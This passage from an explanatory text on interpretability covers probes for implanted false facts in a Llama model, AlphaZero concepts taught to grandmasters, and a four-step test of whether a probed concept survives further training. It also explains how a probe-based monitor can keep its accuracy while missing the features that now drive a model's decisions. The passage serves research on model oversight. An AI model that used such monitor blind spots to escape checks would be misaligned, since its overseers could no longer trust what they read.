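A stricter probe detected differences that the ordinary ones had not. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and added 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics, then tested it on the remaining one. The probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but it missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

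The model had no contrary knowledge of events after its original training data ended, so its new beliefs about them were additions. Where the probe did recognise a falsehood, the model may retain some trace of the truth. But the probe might also have picked up a feature of the training documents, which contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages do. Slocum and colleagues tried to rule this out with the implanted true facts, and caution that a model can represent a claim differently without disbelieving it.

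### Concepts that people lack

If a model's decisions come to depend on a new concept, researchers may have no word for it. *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023) describes an attempt to find such concepts in AlphaZero and teach them to chess grandmasters. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games.

When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible sequences of moves and chooses one. The researchers looked for directions in its activations that were more strongly present along the chosen sequence than along any rejected one. They then filtered the results in two ways:

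1. To check that a concept was teachable, they trained another program on positions that illustrated it and tested that program on positions it had never seen. This step removed 96% of the concepts.
2. To check that a concept was new to people, they tried to rebuild it from patterns in human games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept the concepts that AlphaZero's patterns rebuilt better.

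Each grandmaster first chose moves in a set of positions, then saw what AlphaZero would have played, and finally chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Kim reported that all of them improved, some significantly, but that none of them learned certain concepts. In one position, AlphaZero gave up its queen, which players value at nine points, for pieces worth six. People rarely do this without an immediate gain such as checkmate, but AlphaZero did it for long-term control of the board. The grandmasters could understand the idea in hindsight.

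For the players, this was an ontology addition, since they didn't have to give up the usual values of the pieces. Their improvement is less clear evidence that they learned particular concepts, because they received no explanations and may have become better at guessing AlphaZero's style in general. A comparison group that saw AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

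The study is also relevant to models that continue to train. As an extra safeguard, the researchers used two versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, both better than any human, and kept only positions where the two chose different moves. The concepts behind those choices may have formed or gained influence late in training, so someone who had catalogued everything in the earlier version could have missed them.

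In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, John Hewitt and colleagues, including Kim, try to give such concepts names. They add an invented word to a language model, freeze all of the model's weights, and train only the numbers that represent the word. In one experiment, they trained the word on very short answers, and asking for an answer of this kind then produced a single terse sentence.

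They then asked the model for synonyms of the new word, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they requested a tiramisu recipe and asked for "a lack answer", the model replied with a few clipped words: mascarpone, coffee, ladyfingers, repeat. Although "lack" had looked like a mistake, it described the learned style better than "single-sentence" did, and to some extent it had the same effect on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hewitt and colleagues therefore check each description by putting it back into the model to see whether it produces the same behaviour.

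A word learned in this way is a clearer case of addition than most, because the weights are frozen and the model responds to any prompt without the new word exactly as it did before. But the word was trained for one version of the model. If developers later change the weights, it may produce different behaviour, so researchers would have to repeat the check. The word also names a pattern in examples that people chose, and the model doesn't necessarily use that pattern in its own decisions.

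### A test in four steps

To find out whether an old concept is still valid, researchers need two measurements from before the further training. One is how accurately a probe reads the concept, and the other is how much the model's behaviour changes when they remove the feature. Afterwards they can proceed as follows:

1. **Freeze the old probe.** They apply it to the new model without any changes, including to the cutoff.
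2. **Refit a new one.** They train another probe on the new model with the same examples.
3. **Compare their directions.** They measure the angle between the two, and compare it with the angles for unrelated concepts.
4. **Remove each feature.** They delete the old direction from the activations, then separately the new one, and measure the change in behaviour each time.

The second step, retraining the probe, shows whether the old probe failed because the concept was gone. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching (2025)* gives an example from two Pythia models of different sizes. Probes moved from the smaller model to the larger one worked fairly well on most kinds of data, but not on computer code or language identification. After retraining on the same features, they performed as well as probes made for the larger model, so the information was present and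 the transferred probes had failed to detect it.

The angle matters mainly for the fourth step. If a feature has rotated by θ, removing its old direction leaves a fraction sin θ of the feature, or half of it at 30°. Researchers who removed only the old direction could wrongly conclude that the model had stopped using the concept.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to check prescriptions, and researchers have found its feature for "the patient is pregnant". A probe for this feature is 95% accurate. The model gives the right warning in 90% of cases, but removing the feature lowers this to 50%, a drop of 40 points. After further training, the old probe is 93% accurate, a new probe is 94% accurate, and the two probes' directions are nearly the same. The model now gives the right warning in 91% of cases, and removing either direction lowers this to 83%, a drop of 8 points.

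In this example the model retains the concept but makes little use of it. A monitor based on the probe would still correctly identify pregnant patients, but it would miss most of what now determines the warnings. Anyone who checked only the probe's accuracy would see a drop of two points and probably conclude that nothing important had changed.

| Old probe | New probe | Effect of removal | Likely explanation |
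|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | As large as before | The concept is still valid |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | Large for the new direction | The feature has moved, and the new probe should replace the old one |
| Accurate | Accurate | Much smaller than before | The concept is retained but little used |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Small for both | The concept is gone, or is in a form or layer that the probe can't read |

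The third row needs a further check because a network may have a backup feature. Suppose the hospital's model has developed a second feature, "this drug is restricted for this patient", and either feature is enough to trigger a warning. Removing just one then has little effect. If removing the new feature lowers performance by 10 points and removing both lowers it by 45, the old concept can still trigger warnings when the new one is missing. If removing the new feature alone lowers performance by 40 points, the decisions now depend mainly on it.

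Researchers should also remove some unrelated features for comparison, since damaging a network almost anywhere can make it worse. Du, Tang and colleagues made this comparison for a small set of arithmetic features. Removing them greatly reduced the model's accuracy in maths, while removing random features or formatting features hardly affected it.

An accurate probe doesn't quite prove that a network has kept a concept either. A probe adds up many activations, so it could detect "jade" from separate features for jadeite and nephrite in a network with no feature for jade itself. Its accuracy would then show only that the old concept is easy to recover from the new ones, as the theorem about natural latents guarantees in some cases. To show that the network still represents jade separately, researchers would need to find a feature that responds to both minerals and is used by later layers.

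If the test points to an uncatalogued concept, the AlphaZero study suggests running the old and new versions of the model on the same inputs and collecting the cases where their decisions differ. In the invented example, these would be prescriptions for which only one version gives a warning. A feature is a good candidate for the concept that has taken over if it predicts the new version's decision in those cases and removing it reverses that decision.
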